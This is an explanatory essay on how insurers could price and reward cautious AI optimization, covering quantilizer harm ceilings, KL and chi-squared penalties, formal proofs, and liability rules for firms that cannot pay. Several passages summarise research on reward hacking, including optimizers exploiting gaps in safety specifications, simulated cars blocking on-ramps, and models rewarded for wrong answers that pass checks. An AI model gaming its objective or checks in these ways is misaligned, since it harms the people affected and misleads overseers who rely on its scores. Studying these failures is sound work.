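The available figures suggest that AI incidents are rising in total but falling relative to use. Trout and colleagues combined several public sources into an index of incidents involving advanced AI and another of its use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80 percent over the period. They warn that the data are noisy, cover a short period and combine very different kinds of harm.

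Lawsuits are increasing quickly too. Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140 percent from 2024. If use grew by 350 percent in 2025 as well, new suits per unit of use fell by nearly half. CSIS cites a count by Testudo Global, an AI insurance specialist, in which the cumulative number of US suits over generative AI rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. That percentage is so large partly because there were few such suits in 2021.

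An insurer can't turn these incident counts into a premium without knowing what each incident cost, and public databases rarely include that. Many cases settle privately, and an AI agent can keep producing plausible but wrong results without anyone noticing. The counts also mostly cover chatbots and agents, so insurers can learn almost nothing from them about route planners or process control.

### Estimating a disaster that hasn't happened

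Insurers cover hurricanes and earthquakes, although any one city may go a century without a bad one. They use *catastrophe models*, which simulate thousands of possible years and estimate the damage to each insured building. Trout and colleagues want risk-modeling firms to build similar models for AI that estimate the worst loss to expect in 100 or 250 years.

A model of this kind breaks a disaster into steps that people can study separately. Suppose a planning vendor releases four updates a year. Each has a 2 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw, the vendor's tests miss 10 percent of such flaws, and a quarter of the missed flaws are still unnoticed when the vans leave. Multiplying these numbers gives a yearly chance of 0.2 percent, or one in 500, even if such a disaster has never happened.

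The estimate is still rough, because if each of the three percentages could be twice as high or half as high, the yearly chance could be anywhere from 0.025 to 1.6 percent. The model is more reliable as a guide to prevention. If a dispatcher's check each morning cut the chance of the last step from 25 to 10 percent, the risk would fall by 60 percent regardless of the other two percentages. An insurer could offer a discount for the check with some confidence, though it still wouldn't know the dollar value of that reduction.

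Insurers can also fill the gap with Bayesian methods, which combine a short record with what the insurer already believes. In the simplest case this gives the same formula as experience rating. Suppose chemical plants without the optimizer have had one explosion every 500 years of operation. If the insurer gives that rate as much weight as 500 years of evidence, the optimizer's 1,000 years without an explosion lower the estimated annual chance of one from 0.2 to 0.067 percent, and the expected cost is about $33,000 a year. If it gives the old rate the weight of 5,000 years, the estimate is 0.167 percent and the expected cost is about $83,000. The method produces a usable price and makes the weight given to the old rate explicit, but that weight is a judgment, so two sensible insurers could still quote very different premiums.

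Nuclear insurance suggests that such judgments can be good. Trout describes a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 reactor-years. A detailed government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. Part of their figure may have been an extra charge for uncertainty rather than a forecast, but it was still the safer number to rely on. The government study had multiplied the chances of individual failures, much as in the planner example above, which is also a reason to be cautious about catastrophe models.

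Cyber insurance has a reasonable record as well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet US cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32 percent of their premiums. Trout points out that low limits and exclusions contributed to the low figure, and that an insurer can get the total right without pricing each customer correctly. A discount for caution depends on pricing each customer correctly. There is some evidence that nuclear insurers can distinguish between customers in this way, since their safety ratings of individual sites correlate with those of the regulator and the industry's own institute.

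### Harms that nobody listed

Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with risks they know about but can't measure precisely, and badly with risks they never considered. During COVID-19, for example, life insurers had included pandemics in their models and came through fairly well, while business interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Cyber insurers were also unprepared for criminals exploiting the sudden move to remote work.

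Before September 11, 2001, standard commercial policies in the United States typically covered terrorism at no extra cost. The attacks caused $32.5 billion in insured losses, and afterward Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. An owner who had strengthened a building against terrorists before then could hardly have earned a discount for it, because there was no terrorism premium to reduce.

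A company that uses mild optimization to guard against unforeseen harms has the same problem. If its insurer hasn't thought of a harm, the premium contains nothing for it, and preventing it earns no discount. The company benefits only if the harm later happens to somebody else and insurers start charging for it.

Insurers sometimes start accounting for a risk before it causes a disaster. In the 1990s, publicity about the year 2000 computer bug led them to exclude it from policies and press customers to fix their software. Near misses could similarly alert insurers to risks from optimizers. If a driver reports that the planner has filled a van with e-bike batteries, the insurer can start asking other fleets about batteries before one of their vans catches fire.

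## What mild optimization and formal proofs tell an insurer

When an insurer has no claims history, mild optimization and formal proofs can provide other evidence, because both limit in advance what a system will do. For a quantilizer, an underwriter can calculate a ceiling on expected claims that applies even to harms nobody has listed, but it is often too high to be useful. A proof can give a much lower ceiling, but only for harms that the safety specification covers, and doubt about the specification usually adds more to the premium than the risk that remains after the proof.

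### A ceiling on expected claims

A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of plans, its *base distribution*, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. For the parcel company, the base distribution could be the plans that its experienced dispatchers would make. Suppose they would make plan *a* with probability *b*(*a*). The quantilizer never picks a plan outside the top fraction. The plans inside it originally had a total probability of *q*, and now they have to add up to 1, so each becomes 1/*q* times as likely. For every plan, the quantilizer's probability *p*(*a*) therefore satisfies

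*p*(*a*) ≤ *b*(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* causes, in dollars, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the dispatchers

The proof applies to any kind of harm. If the dispatchers would fill a van with e-bike batteries on one night in 100,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will do so on at most one night in 10,000, even if neither the company nor its insurer has considered that risk.

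Suppose the parcel company with 200 vans still planned its routes by hand, and its crashes cost $1 million a year. The table shows the ceilings for different values of *q*, with a 30 percent loading on the premium. It also shows how many standard deviations higher the plans would score, on average, than the dispatchers' plans if the scores follow a bell curve.

| *q* | Average gain in score | Ceiling on expected claims | Ceiling on premium |
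|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the dispatchers) | 0 | $1 million | $1.3 million |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | $2 million | $2.6 million |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | $10 million | $13 million |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | $100 million | $130 million |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.1 roughly doubles the gain but makes the ceiling five times as high. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no method with the same ceiling can achieve a higher expected score, so the company gives up no more performance than the guarantee requires.

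The ceiling still holds if the company works from a sample, for example by picking at random from the top 100 of 1,000 dispatchers' plans. If it always picked the best of the 1,000, the ceiling would rise to 1,000 times the dispatchers' claims, and with the best of ten million it would rise to ten million times, which is too high to offer any protection.

### When the ceiling is useful

Actual claims would nearly always be far below the ceiling. A quantilizer reaches it only if every harmful plan is in the top-scoring fraction. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer causes no more harm than the dispatchers do. Even the aggressive planner costs this company only $1.2 million a year in crashes, well below the $2 million ceiling for *q* = 0.5. An underwriter with a few years of crash records would base the price on those instead of the theorem.

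The theorem is more useful for rare disasters, because it applies before the system has run. At the chemical plants described earlier, human operators caused one $50 million explosion every 500 years of operation, or $100,000 per plant per year. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chose each plant's yearly operating plan from the kinds of plans operators use, explosions would cost at most $200,000 per plant per year on average. A new version of an ordinary optimizer that had run for 50 system-years without an explosion could still cost $3 million per plant per year.

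The theorem suits insurers because a claim can't be negative. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the unmeasured effects of a plan can be very bad but not very good. If unmeasured losses are capped but unmeasured gains aren't, either full optimization or plain imitation gives a better guarantee. A company whose insurer pays for almost every loss nearly has such a cap, so it has less reason than its insurer to choose a quantilizer.

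Many other cautious planners have no such ceiling. Bilato and colleagues' planner adds a safety term to its objective and picks the plan with the best total. Carey shows that a system that picks the single best action can cause unlimited hidden harm, even if its objective also rewards imitating people. A safety term may prevent more ordinary crashes than a quantilizer would, but it guards only against harms that somebody included in the objective.

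The ceiling also depends on knowing what the dispatchers' own plans would cost today. Once an AI planner takes over, the company stops collecting data on those plans, while traffic and jury awards keep changing. The company could let dispatchers plan 5 percent of its routes, but those ten vans would have only one or two crashes a year, too few for a reliable estimate. Skilled dispatchers may also become scarce. Catalini and colleagues warn that automating junior work cuts off the supply of experienced people who could check the machines.

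The LessWrong forum's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for route planning, where a company can collect thousands of real plans and rank them. That description is fairer for systems that have to learn the base distribution. Carey's test systems only approximated quantilizers, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them. They also performed best in a simulated hopping task for which the theory offered no guarantee.

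### Harm that builds up over many decisions

So far each plan has been a single choice, but a planner chooses again every night. If the total harm is the sum of each night's harm, the ceiling still holds, because each night's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the dispatchers'. The ceiling fails when harm depends on a combination of nights.

Suppose dispatchers give a driver a heavy route on half of all nights, as if by tossing a coin. The chance that any given ten nights in a row are all heavy is then 1 in 1,024. If plans with the heavy route always score higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will choose one every night, making ten in a row certain. The driver may then fall asleep at the wheel, even though no single night's plan was unusual.

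In general, the ceiling rises from 1/*q* to (1/*q*)^*T* over *T* separate choices. With *q* = 0.1, ten choices raise it to ten billion. A chemical plant's optimizer that adjusts the temperature every minute makes more than half a million choices a year, so the $200,000 ceiling wouldn't apply to an explosion caused by pressure building up over many small adjustments.

The company could instead have the quantilizer choose whole ten-night schedules, which would bring the ceiling back to 1/*q*. But good and bad nights partly cancel out within a schedule, so there is less to gain from picking a high-scoring one. If the nights are independent, choosing schedules from the top half achieves only about a third of the gain from choosing each night's plan from the top half. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy extends quantilization to sequences by assuming that costs are independent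 from step to step, and gives an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. An underwriter would have to ask which harms break that assumption. Tired drivers and worn brakes are the obvious ones for a delivery fleet, and a limit on consecutive heavy shifts would deal with driver fatigue.

### Systems trained to stay close to people

Many AI systems learn by trial and error instead of ranking a list of plans. To keep them from doing anything too strange, developers often penalize them for departing from a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates experienced dispatchers. Whether this reassures an insurer depends on how the developers measure the departure.

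The usual measure is the *KL divergence*. It averages, over the choices the trained system makes, the logarithm of how many times more likely each choice is under that system than under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy makes a plan that causes a $50 million fire one night in a million, while the trained system does so one night in 1,000 and otherwise behaves the same. The expected cost of fires rises from $50 to $50,000 a night. The table compares this system with a quantilizer.

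| | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest increase in any plan's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 2 times |
| System that makes the dangerous plan more often | 0.006 | 1.0 | 1,000 times |

KL divergence puts the dangerous system more than 100 times closer to its reference policy than the quantilizer is. The logarithm shrinks the plan's thousandfold increase in probability, and the average gives that increase little weight because the plan is still rare. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the increase without taking the logarithm, then subtracts one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of distances that runs from KL divergence through a version of chi-squared to the largest increase in probability. The quantilizer's ceiling limits this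 last measure, which is the strictest.

An insurer can use the chi-squared divergence to calculate an upper bound on how far expected claims exceed the reference policy's. The bound is the square root of the divergence times the standard deviation of the reference policy's claims. In the fire example, that standard deviation is about $50,000 a night, so the bound is almost exactly the true increase. But the standard deviation depends heavily on rare disasters, for which the insurer has the least data.

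Whether a KL penalty works depends on the errors in the proxy objective. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if those errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy while doing no more real good than that policy. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to a plan's real worth, a KL penalty allows real improvement. Selecting only actions with extremely high scores has the same weakness under heavy-tailed errors. Lowering a quantilizer's *q* could therefore eventually raise the ceiling on harm without improving its plans.

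Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score chatbots' answers and found their scores consistent with light tails. Nobody has shown that parcels per hour also has light tails. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the scores heavy-tailed and trained a small language model on them. Under a KL penalty, the language model's quality, as measured by a stronger model, rose and then collapsed. Under stricter penalties, it usually rose and leveled off.

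Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a chi-squared penalty and prove what it can guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under the reference policy, and measure improvements in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²) × chi-squared divergence))

The formula also applies to quantilizers. If *r* is 0.8 and scores follow a bell curve, *q* = 0.5 guarantees a true improvement of about 0.25 standard deviations. At *q* = 0.1 the guaranteed improvement falls slightly below zero, because the divergence is nine times as large. A company that can estimate *r* from its dispatchers' records could use the formula to decide how strongly its planner should optimize.

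Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that developers should compare a system with the reference policy by the situations it reaches, as well as by its individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a controller saved money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual actions didn't improve on the reference policy, while penalizing unusual situations improved the health score by about a third. In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, and the true score was 25 times worse than the reference policy's. With the chi-squared penalty, the score was about twice as good as the reference policy's.

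A company may not be able to match these results. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their method using the true goal, which a company wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues also found that systems trained with that method sometimes reached situations the reference policy never did, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Their own method trains for the worst true goal that fits the known correlation, and did better in worst-case tests.

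An insurer could ask how often a system enters situations that its reference policy never reached. A measured rate of zero wouldn't prove that the system never does this, because Liu and colleagues suspect that their detector misses rare events.

The reference policy can also be a poor copy of the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system kept close to a learned imitation of people may still not act like them. In a new situation, a good imitator can't rule out actions that the people would never take, so it gives those actions a small probability, and an optimizer can then choose them. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model while keeping it close to an imitation, the result was bad but not catastrophic.

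If the parcel company's dispatchers never fill a van with batteries but the imitator sometimes does, the ceiling should not be calculated from the dispatchers' claims record. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. Their exact version takes too much computation to run, but a planner could still hand the routes back to a dispatcher in unusual conditions, such as the night a bridge closes.

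Keeping a system's behavior close to what people do also limits its benefits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a weak reference policy limits the trained system's performance, while loosening the penalty for departing from that policy lets the system exploit errors in the proxy. A fleet with mediocre dispatchers would therefore have a larger performance gap than one with good dispatchers at the same penalty setting.

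### What a proof is worth in dollars

A formal proof can rule out a dangerous plan however often people would have chosen it. Suppose a certificate shows that a system has a probability of at most *ε* of violating its safety specification in a year, provided that the world model behind the proof is right. Let *m* be the chance that the model or the specification is wrong, and *L* the largest possible loss. The worst case is that every violation and every such error leads to the largest loss, so

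expected loss ≤ (*ε* + *m*) × *L* + losses that the specification permits

If *ε* is one in a million, *m* is 1 percent and *L* is $50 million, the failures that the proof allows cost at most $50 a year, while doubt about the model and specification costs up to $500,000. Halving that doubt would save up to $250,000, but making the proof a thousand times stronger would save less than $50. The company should therefore spend its next dollar on checking the model against real traffic or chemistry.

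The formula is pessimistic, since most mistakes in a model don't cause the worst possible disaster within a year. If only one in ten did, the doubt would cost $50,000. An underwriter could estimate *m* from the record of similar certified systems. By the rule for clean records, 300 system-years without a failure would support a figure of about 1 percent, if the certificates didn't all rely on the same world model.

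The underwriter should also check what period the bound covers. A bound of one failure in a million per shift is much weaker than one in a million per year. With 380,000 shifts a year, the larger parcel company could expect up to 0.38 failures a year. If each could cost $50 million, the $50 in the earlier calculation would become as much as $19 million.

For ordinary crashes, the losses that the specification permits matter most. The larger company's cautious planner still leads to about 184 crashes a year, which cost $5.5 million. A certificate that limits speeding and working hours permits most of these crashes, because careful drivers also have crashes. A proof can lower the premium for them only if its limits prevent some of them.

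Industrial safety equipment already comes with similar figures. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a safety function that runs continuously at integrity level 2 must have a dangerous failure rate below one in a million per hour. That allows up to a 0.9 percent chance of a dangerous failure over a year, or $440,000 in expected losses if a failure costs $50 million. Level 3 is ten times stricter. These figures mainly describe random hardware faults. For software mistakes, the standard prescribes careful development methods instead of a measured failure rate.

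The certificate would usually cover a device separate from the optimizer, such as a valve that shuts the plant down when the pressure gets too high. This can provide a guarantee without making the optimizer less aggressive, as long as the valve works. Insurers' engineers can consider such equipment when they survey a plant. But policies that state a price for a functional-safety certificate or a formal proof are hard to find, and AIUC's certificate for AI agents relies on tests.

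A company could combine the two methods by discarding every plan that fails verification and using a quantilizer on the rest. If 80 percent of the dispatchers' plans pass, the ceiling for *q* = 0.5 rises from 2 to 2.5 times the dispatchers' expected harm. In return, verification excludes the dangers covered by the specification, while the quantilizer still limits how often the planner can choose plans with dangers the specification missed.

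### Meeting the specification while moving the risk

An optimizer tends to exploit gaps in its safety specification, such as a missing rule against blocking the cycle lane, just as it exploits gaps in its objective. A company can deliberately do something similar by giving its tightest delivery slots to a contractor whose vans the certificate doesn't cover, or by having drivers load the vans before their official shift. Either practice would make the certified fleet look safer without reducing the number of people hurt.

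More data from the certified system may not reveal the problem. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied AI models trained with automated checks, such as whether code passes a set of tests. Some wrong answers pass the checks, and the training rewards them. They proved that even a complete record of the training isn't enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were right. They also proved that no correction based on that record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking some of the right ones.

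The proof assumes that the checks never reject a correct answer and that nobody has any other information about correctness. An insurer is in a somewhat better position because it also sees crash claims. But if its only evidence is a log in which every plan passes the certificate's checks, it has the same problem.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of the accepted answers. When a language model's score was rising while its accuracy fell, corrections based on audits reversed the decline in accuracy. For vans, an auditor could ride along on randomly chosen shifts or interview the drivers afterward. If 2 percent of certified shifts involve some danger that the certificate misses, 150 random audits have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such shift. At a hypothetical $200 each, the audits would cost $30,000 a year, or about 0.4 percent of an $8 million premium.

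The auditors have to recognize the danger when they see it, so they shouldn't just repeat the certificate's own checks. Using another AI system as the auditor may not help much. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking each other can share blind spots and create false confidence.

### Terms for an insurance policy

An insurer that gives a discount for mild optimization or a proof has to define what qualifies. For a quantilizer, the policy would need to state *q*, where the base plans come from, and whether the system chooses one night's routes or a whole schedule. It should also require a log of every random draw. Otherwise, a manager could draw ten plans and use the highest-scoring one, which would make the ceiling ten times as high without changing *q*.

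For a verified system, the policy should identify the exact software version and the assumptions behind the proof. If the proof assumes that journeys take at most 20 percent longer than forecast, it gives no assurance on a night when snow doubles journey times. The company could agree to switch to its dispatchers' plans whenever conditions fall outside the assumptions, and the insurer could check the logs to confirm that it did.

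The company would also have to tell the insurer before it changes the version, the settings or the source of base plans. A vendor that releases four updates a year might need four new proofs, although a good verification tool could reuse much of the earlier work. Security fixes need an exception, because waiting for the insurer's approval may leave a dangerous flaw open. The company could install the fix immediately and report it within a few days.

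To stop the company from moving risk to contractors, the insurer could count injuries per parcel delivered, whoever drives the van. A contractor's insurer would normally pay for the contractor's crashes, so the parcel company would have to collect the figures to qualify for its discount. The insurer should also count drivers' injuries and complaints, since claims on the company's own liability policy would not include them.

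With reliable logs, the insurer could give the discount day by day and withhold it for any day the company breaks these terms, instead of withdrawing cover. Suppose the larger company sets its planner a third of the way toward full caution and earns a third of the 15 percent discount, or $400,000 a year, which is about $1,300 per working day. If it turned the caution off for the 20 working days before Christmas, it would lose about $26,000 of the discount. The insurer should charge more than that if rushed schedules cause more crashes in December.

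## Harms larger than the firm or its insurer can pay for

A court can't collect more than a company and its insurer can pay. If a company's optimizer could cause a disaster that costs far more than the company is worth, most of the loss would fall on the victims, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. Governments can correct this by making the company buy insurance, provided that the premium depends on how cautiously it runs the system. Several other remedies compensate victims without giving the company much reason to be careful.

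### A company with little to lose

Suppose a chemical company worth $30 million can run its optimizer aggressively or cautiously. The aggressive setting saves the company $1 million a year but adds a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a toxic release that would cause $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $2.5 million a year, more than the setting saves. But the company can't lose more than the $30 million it owns, so its own expected loss is only $150,000 a year. On average, it gains $850,000 a year by choosing the aggressive setting.

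Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that companies whose possible harm exceeds their assets tend to take too little care and to engage in dangerous activities they should avoid. In this example, only a company worth more than $200 million would choose caution. A poorer company also has no reason to limit the damage by, say, building a containment wall that would cut the harm from $500 million to $250 million, because either sum would bankrupt it.

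Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability. Suppose the yearly chance of a release is 0.5 percent under the cautious setting and 1 percent under the aggressive one. Switching to the cautious setting halves the company's expected payments under strict liability but removes them under negligence, so under negligence any company worth more than $100 million would switch. This assumes that victims could prove the aggressive setting was negligent.

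The problem is worst where an optimizer controls something that can do enormous damage quickly, such as a chemical plant or an electricity grid. Even a big company may be unable to pay for the damage. PG&E, California's largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. A wholesaler that orders too much stock, by contrast, bears most of the harm itself. A food wholesaler might be an exception if its optimizer kept products on sale for too long, since Shavell lists spoiled food among the harms that could exhaust a large enterprise's assets. The parcel company can afford an ordinary $30,000 crash, but it earns $8 million a year, so a $50 million tunnel fire could ruin it.

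Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose, for example by putting a dangerous plant in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing else. Courts or legislators could make the parent company liable, which would encourage caution if the parent has enough to lose and controls how the subsidiary runs its optimizer.

### Why the company won't insure itself

A $500 million policy would cost the chemical company at least $2.5 million a year under the aggressive setting. Only $150,000 of that would pay for losses the company would otherwise bear, and the other 94 percent would protect the victims. Shavell concludes that a company in this position may rationally buy no insurance, even if it dislikes risk.

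A smaller policy wouldn't help the company much either. If it bought $100 million of cover, the victims could take that and the company's own $30 million. The company would need more than $470 million of cover before it kept anything after a release. It may still buy a small policy for ordinary accidents, or because a customer insists on one, but that gives it no extra reason to worry about the disaster.

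### Oil and gas drillers in Texas

An old, unplugged oil well can pollute groundwater, and a small driller could escape the bill by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas began requiring drillers to buy private insurance they wouldn't choose for themselves, in the form of bonds, for damage they couldn't pay for. Insurers set the price partly by a driller's finances and partly by its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

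*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the state's records to compare small and large drillers before and after the change. Large drillers already had enough assets to pay for most damage, so the law should have affected them much less. Small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' barely changed. A swing in the oil price would probably have affected both groups, so the difference is good evidence that the law worked.

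Some of the improvement came from the small drillers with the worst environmental records leaving the industry. Many others cut production. Boomhower found that larger companies with better records took over most of the production these drillers gave up. Some expensive drilling stopped altogether, and its environmental harm may have outweighed its value.

The law solved only part of the problem. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes aging American wells passing to a series of ever-smaller companies, whose bonds are so small that getting them back gives the companies little reason to plug the wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to lower-revenue companies. After a transfer, a well produces about as much as similar wells but is less likely to be plugged. In Texas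 itself, the available money still isn't enough to retire the thousands of low-producing wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

A chemical company could limit its liability by selling its most dangerous plant to a smaller owner. A government could prevent this by basing the required insurance cover on the harm the plant could cause, whoever owns it.

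### Requiring assets or insurance

A government could ban companies worth less than $200 million from running plants like this one. The ban would keep out companies with little to lose, and the rest would be careful out of self-interest, though the ban itself wouldn't reward care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that such a rule also shuts out some small companies whose work is worth the risk.

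Compulsory insurance lets the small company stay in business and can make it pay for the risk it creates. The table shows how much the aggressive setting would cost a company per year under different arrangements, excluding the insurer's loading. That setting saves $1 million, so the company chooses caution only if the cost exceeds that amount.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost of the aggressive setting | Company's choice |
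|---|---|---|
| Worth $30m, no insurance | $150,000 | Aggressive |
| Worth $300m, no insurance | $1.5 million | Cautious |
| Worth $30m, $500m of cover, same premium for both settings | $0 | Aggressive |
| Worth $30m, $500m of cover, premium depends on setting | $2.5 million | Cautious |
| Worth $30m, $200m of cover, premium depends on setting | $1.15 million | Cautious |

If the insurer can't see the setting, compulsory insurance guarantees payment but weakens the company's incentive to be cautious, because the company no longer risks even its own $30 million. Shavell finds that an asset requirement may then be the better rule. If the insurer can see the setting, any required cover above $170 million would be enough to make this company cautious, even if it is less than the whole harm, though at that level victims of a release would still go uncompensated for most of their losses.

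Federal law in the United States requires most interstate freight trucks to carry at least $750,000 of liability insurance, a minimum set in the 1980s. One death can cost more than that. The rule ensures that victims get some compensation, but insurers can still ignore how a company plans its routes.

### How much cover AI developers can buy

A government can't usefully require insurance that nobody sells. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Specialist AI insurers offer even lower limits.

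Even this insurance might not pay out after a catastrophe. Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have enough assets to survive a bill of that size. A smaller developer might be bankrupted by it.

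Insurers can't pay for a large enough harm either. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its premium would reflect less than a thousandth of the harm. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Weil would also keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

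### A mandate for catastrophes only

Trout would require only the few most advanced AI developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need around $2 billion of cover or more from an insurer with a high financial rating, and the policy couldn't exclude critical infrastructure failures or chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Trout argues that making many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm would achieve little, because insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where they could, and work out what to charge only as claims came in.

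The mandate would also bar *captives*, insurers owned by the company they insure. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored them. A captive can set money aside for victims, but it answers to the same managers who chose the aggressive system. If it charges too little, no outsider loses money until the captive runs out of money.

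Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent of the limit. Trout expects that insurers wouldn't offer cover much above $500 million. Governments would then have to encourage AI developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't.

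At the same rates, $170 million of cover would cost the chemical company $10 million to $17 million a year, which would force it to close. Its real premium should be much lower, because insurers know far more about chemical plants than about advanced AI. But the example shows how a mandate can stop a useful activity when insurers charge heavily for uncertainty.

It is also unclear how much Trout's mandate would reward caution. Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to tell safer developers from less safe ones, and may base premiums on rough measures such as the scale of a developer's operations. Such premiums would discourage wide deployment, but a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size. Insurers could still require particular safeguards before offering cover. For the chemical company, a premium based on tons produced would have the same weakness, while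 one based on temperature and pressure would reward caution directly.

### Punishing near misses

Courts could also act before a catastrophe, while the company can still pay. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused an uninsurable one. For example, an AI running a drug trial might manipulate people into taking part. The company would compensate the injured participants and pay for the much larger risk the incident revealed.

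Suppose the chemical company's aggressive setting causes one small leak every ten years on average, and 20 such leaks for every disastrous release. If a court adds $25 million to the damages for each leak, the company expects to pay an extra $2.5 million a year, which equals the expected annual harm from disastrous releases. The company can afford each award and can avoid most of them by choosing the cautious setting. The added damages therefore reward caution without requiring an insurer to inspect the optimizer.

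The method depends on near misses being common. If there were only five leaks for every disaster, the aggressive setting would still be profitable even if a court took everything the company owned after each leak. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there were ten. If warnings turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring advanced AI to get government approval, as drugs must.

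American courts might not allow such large punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a leak did $500,000 of harm, a $25 million award would be 50 times that amount. The Court has also let judges consider the harm that could have happened, but someone would have to estimate it, and the company would surely dispute the estimate. Large awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses.

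### Sharing the bill across an industry

Two hundred companies worth $30 million each could together pay for a $500 million release by contributing $2.5 million apiece. They could do this voluntarily by forming a mutual. Weil suggests that the law could impose something similar on AI developers by making each pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes.

Sharing losses guarantees payment much more reliably than it rewards caution. If the mutual splits every loss equally, the aggressive company expects to pay only $12,500 a year for the risk it adds, down from $150,000 before the mutual protected its assets. But the other 199 members together expect to pay almost $2.5 million a year for that risk, so they have reason to inspect the company's plant and charge it more, or to expel it. The nuclear operators' mutual has this kind of power over its members. A public fund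 that collects the same fee from everyone usually doesn't, and Trout expects such funds to produce the weakest incentives. The US oil spill fund, for instance, gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel.

Equal contributions would work poorly in the AI industry, since a small developer can't pay as much as Google. Shares could depend on revenue or computing power, but these measure a developer's size and are weak indicators of how careful it is.

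### The government as the last insurer

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance for nuclear power in the United States with a limit on liability, and Congress later added a layer of coverage shared by the industry. Each large reactor site now carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The owners' liability stops there, and Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

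Only the first layer gives an operator a direct reward for running a safer plant, because the premium depends partly on safety. In the second layer, an operator owes the same amount per reactor whether the accident happened at its own plant or a competitor's, and it has no liability for harm above the limit. Weil argues that a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes.

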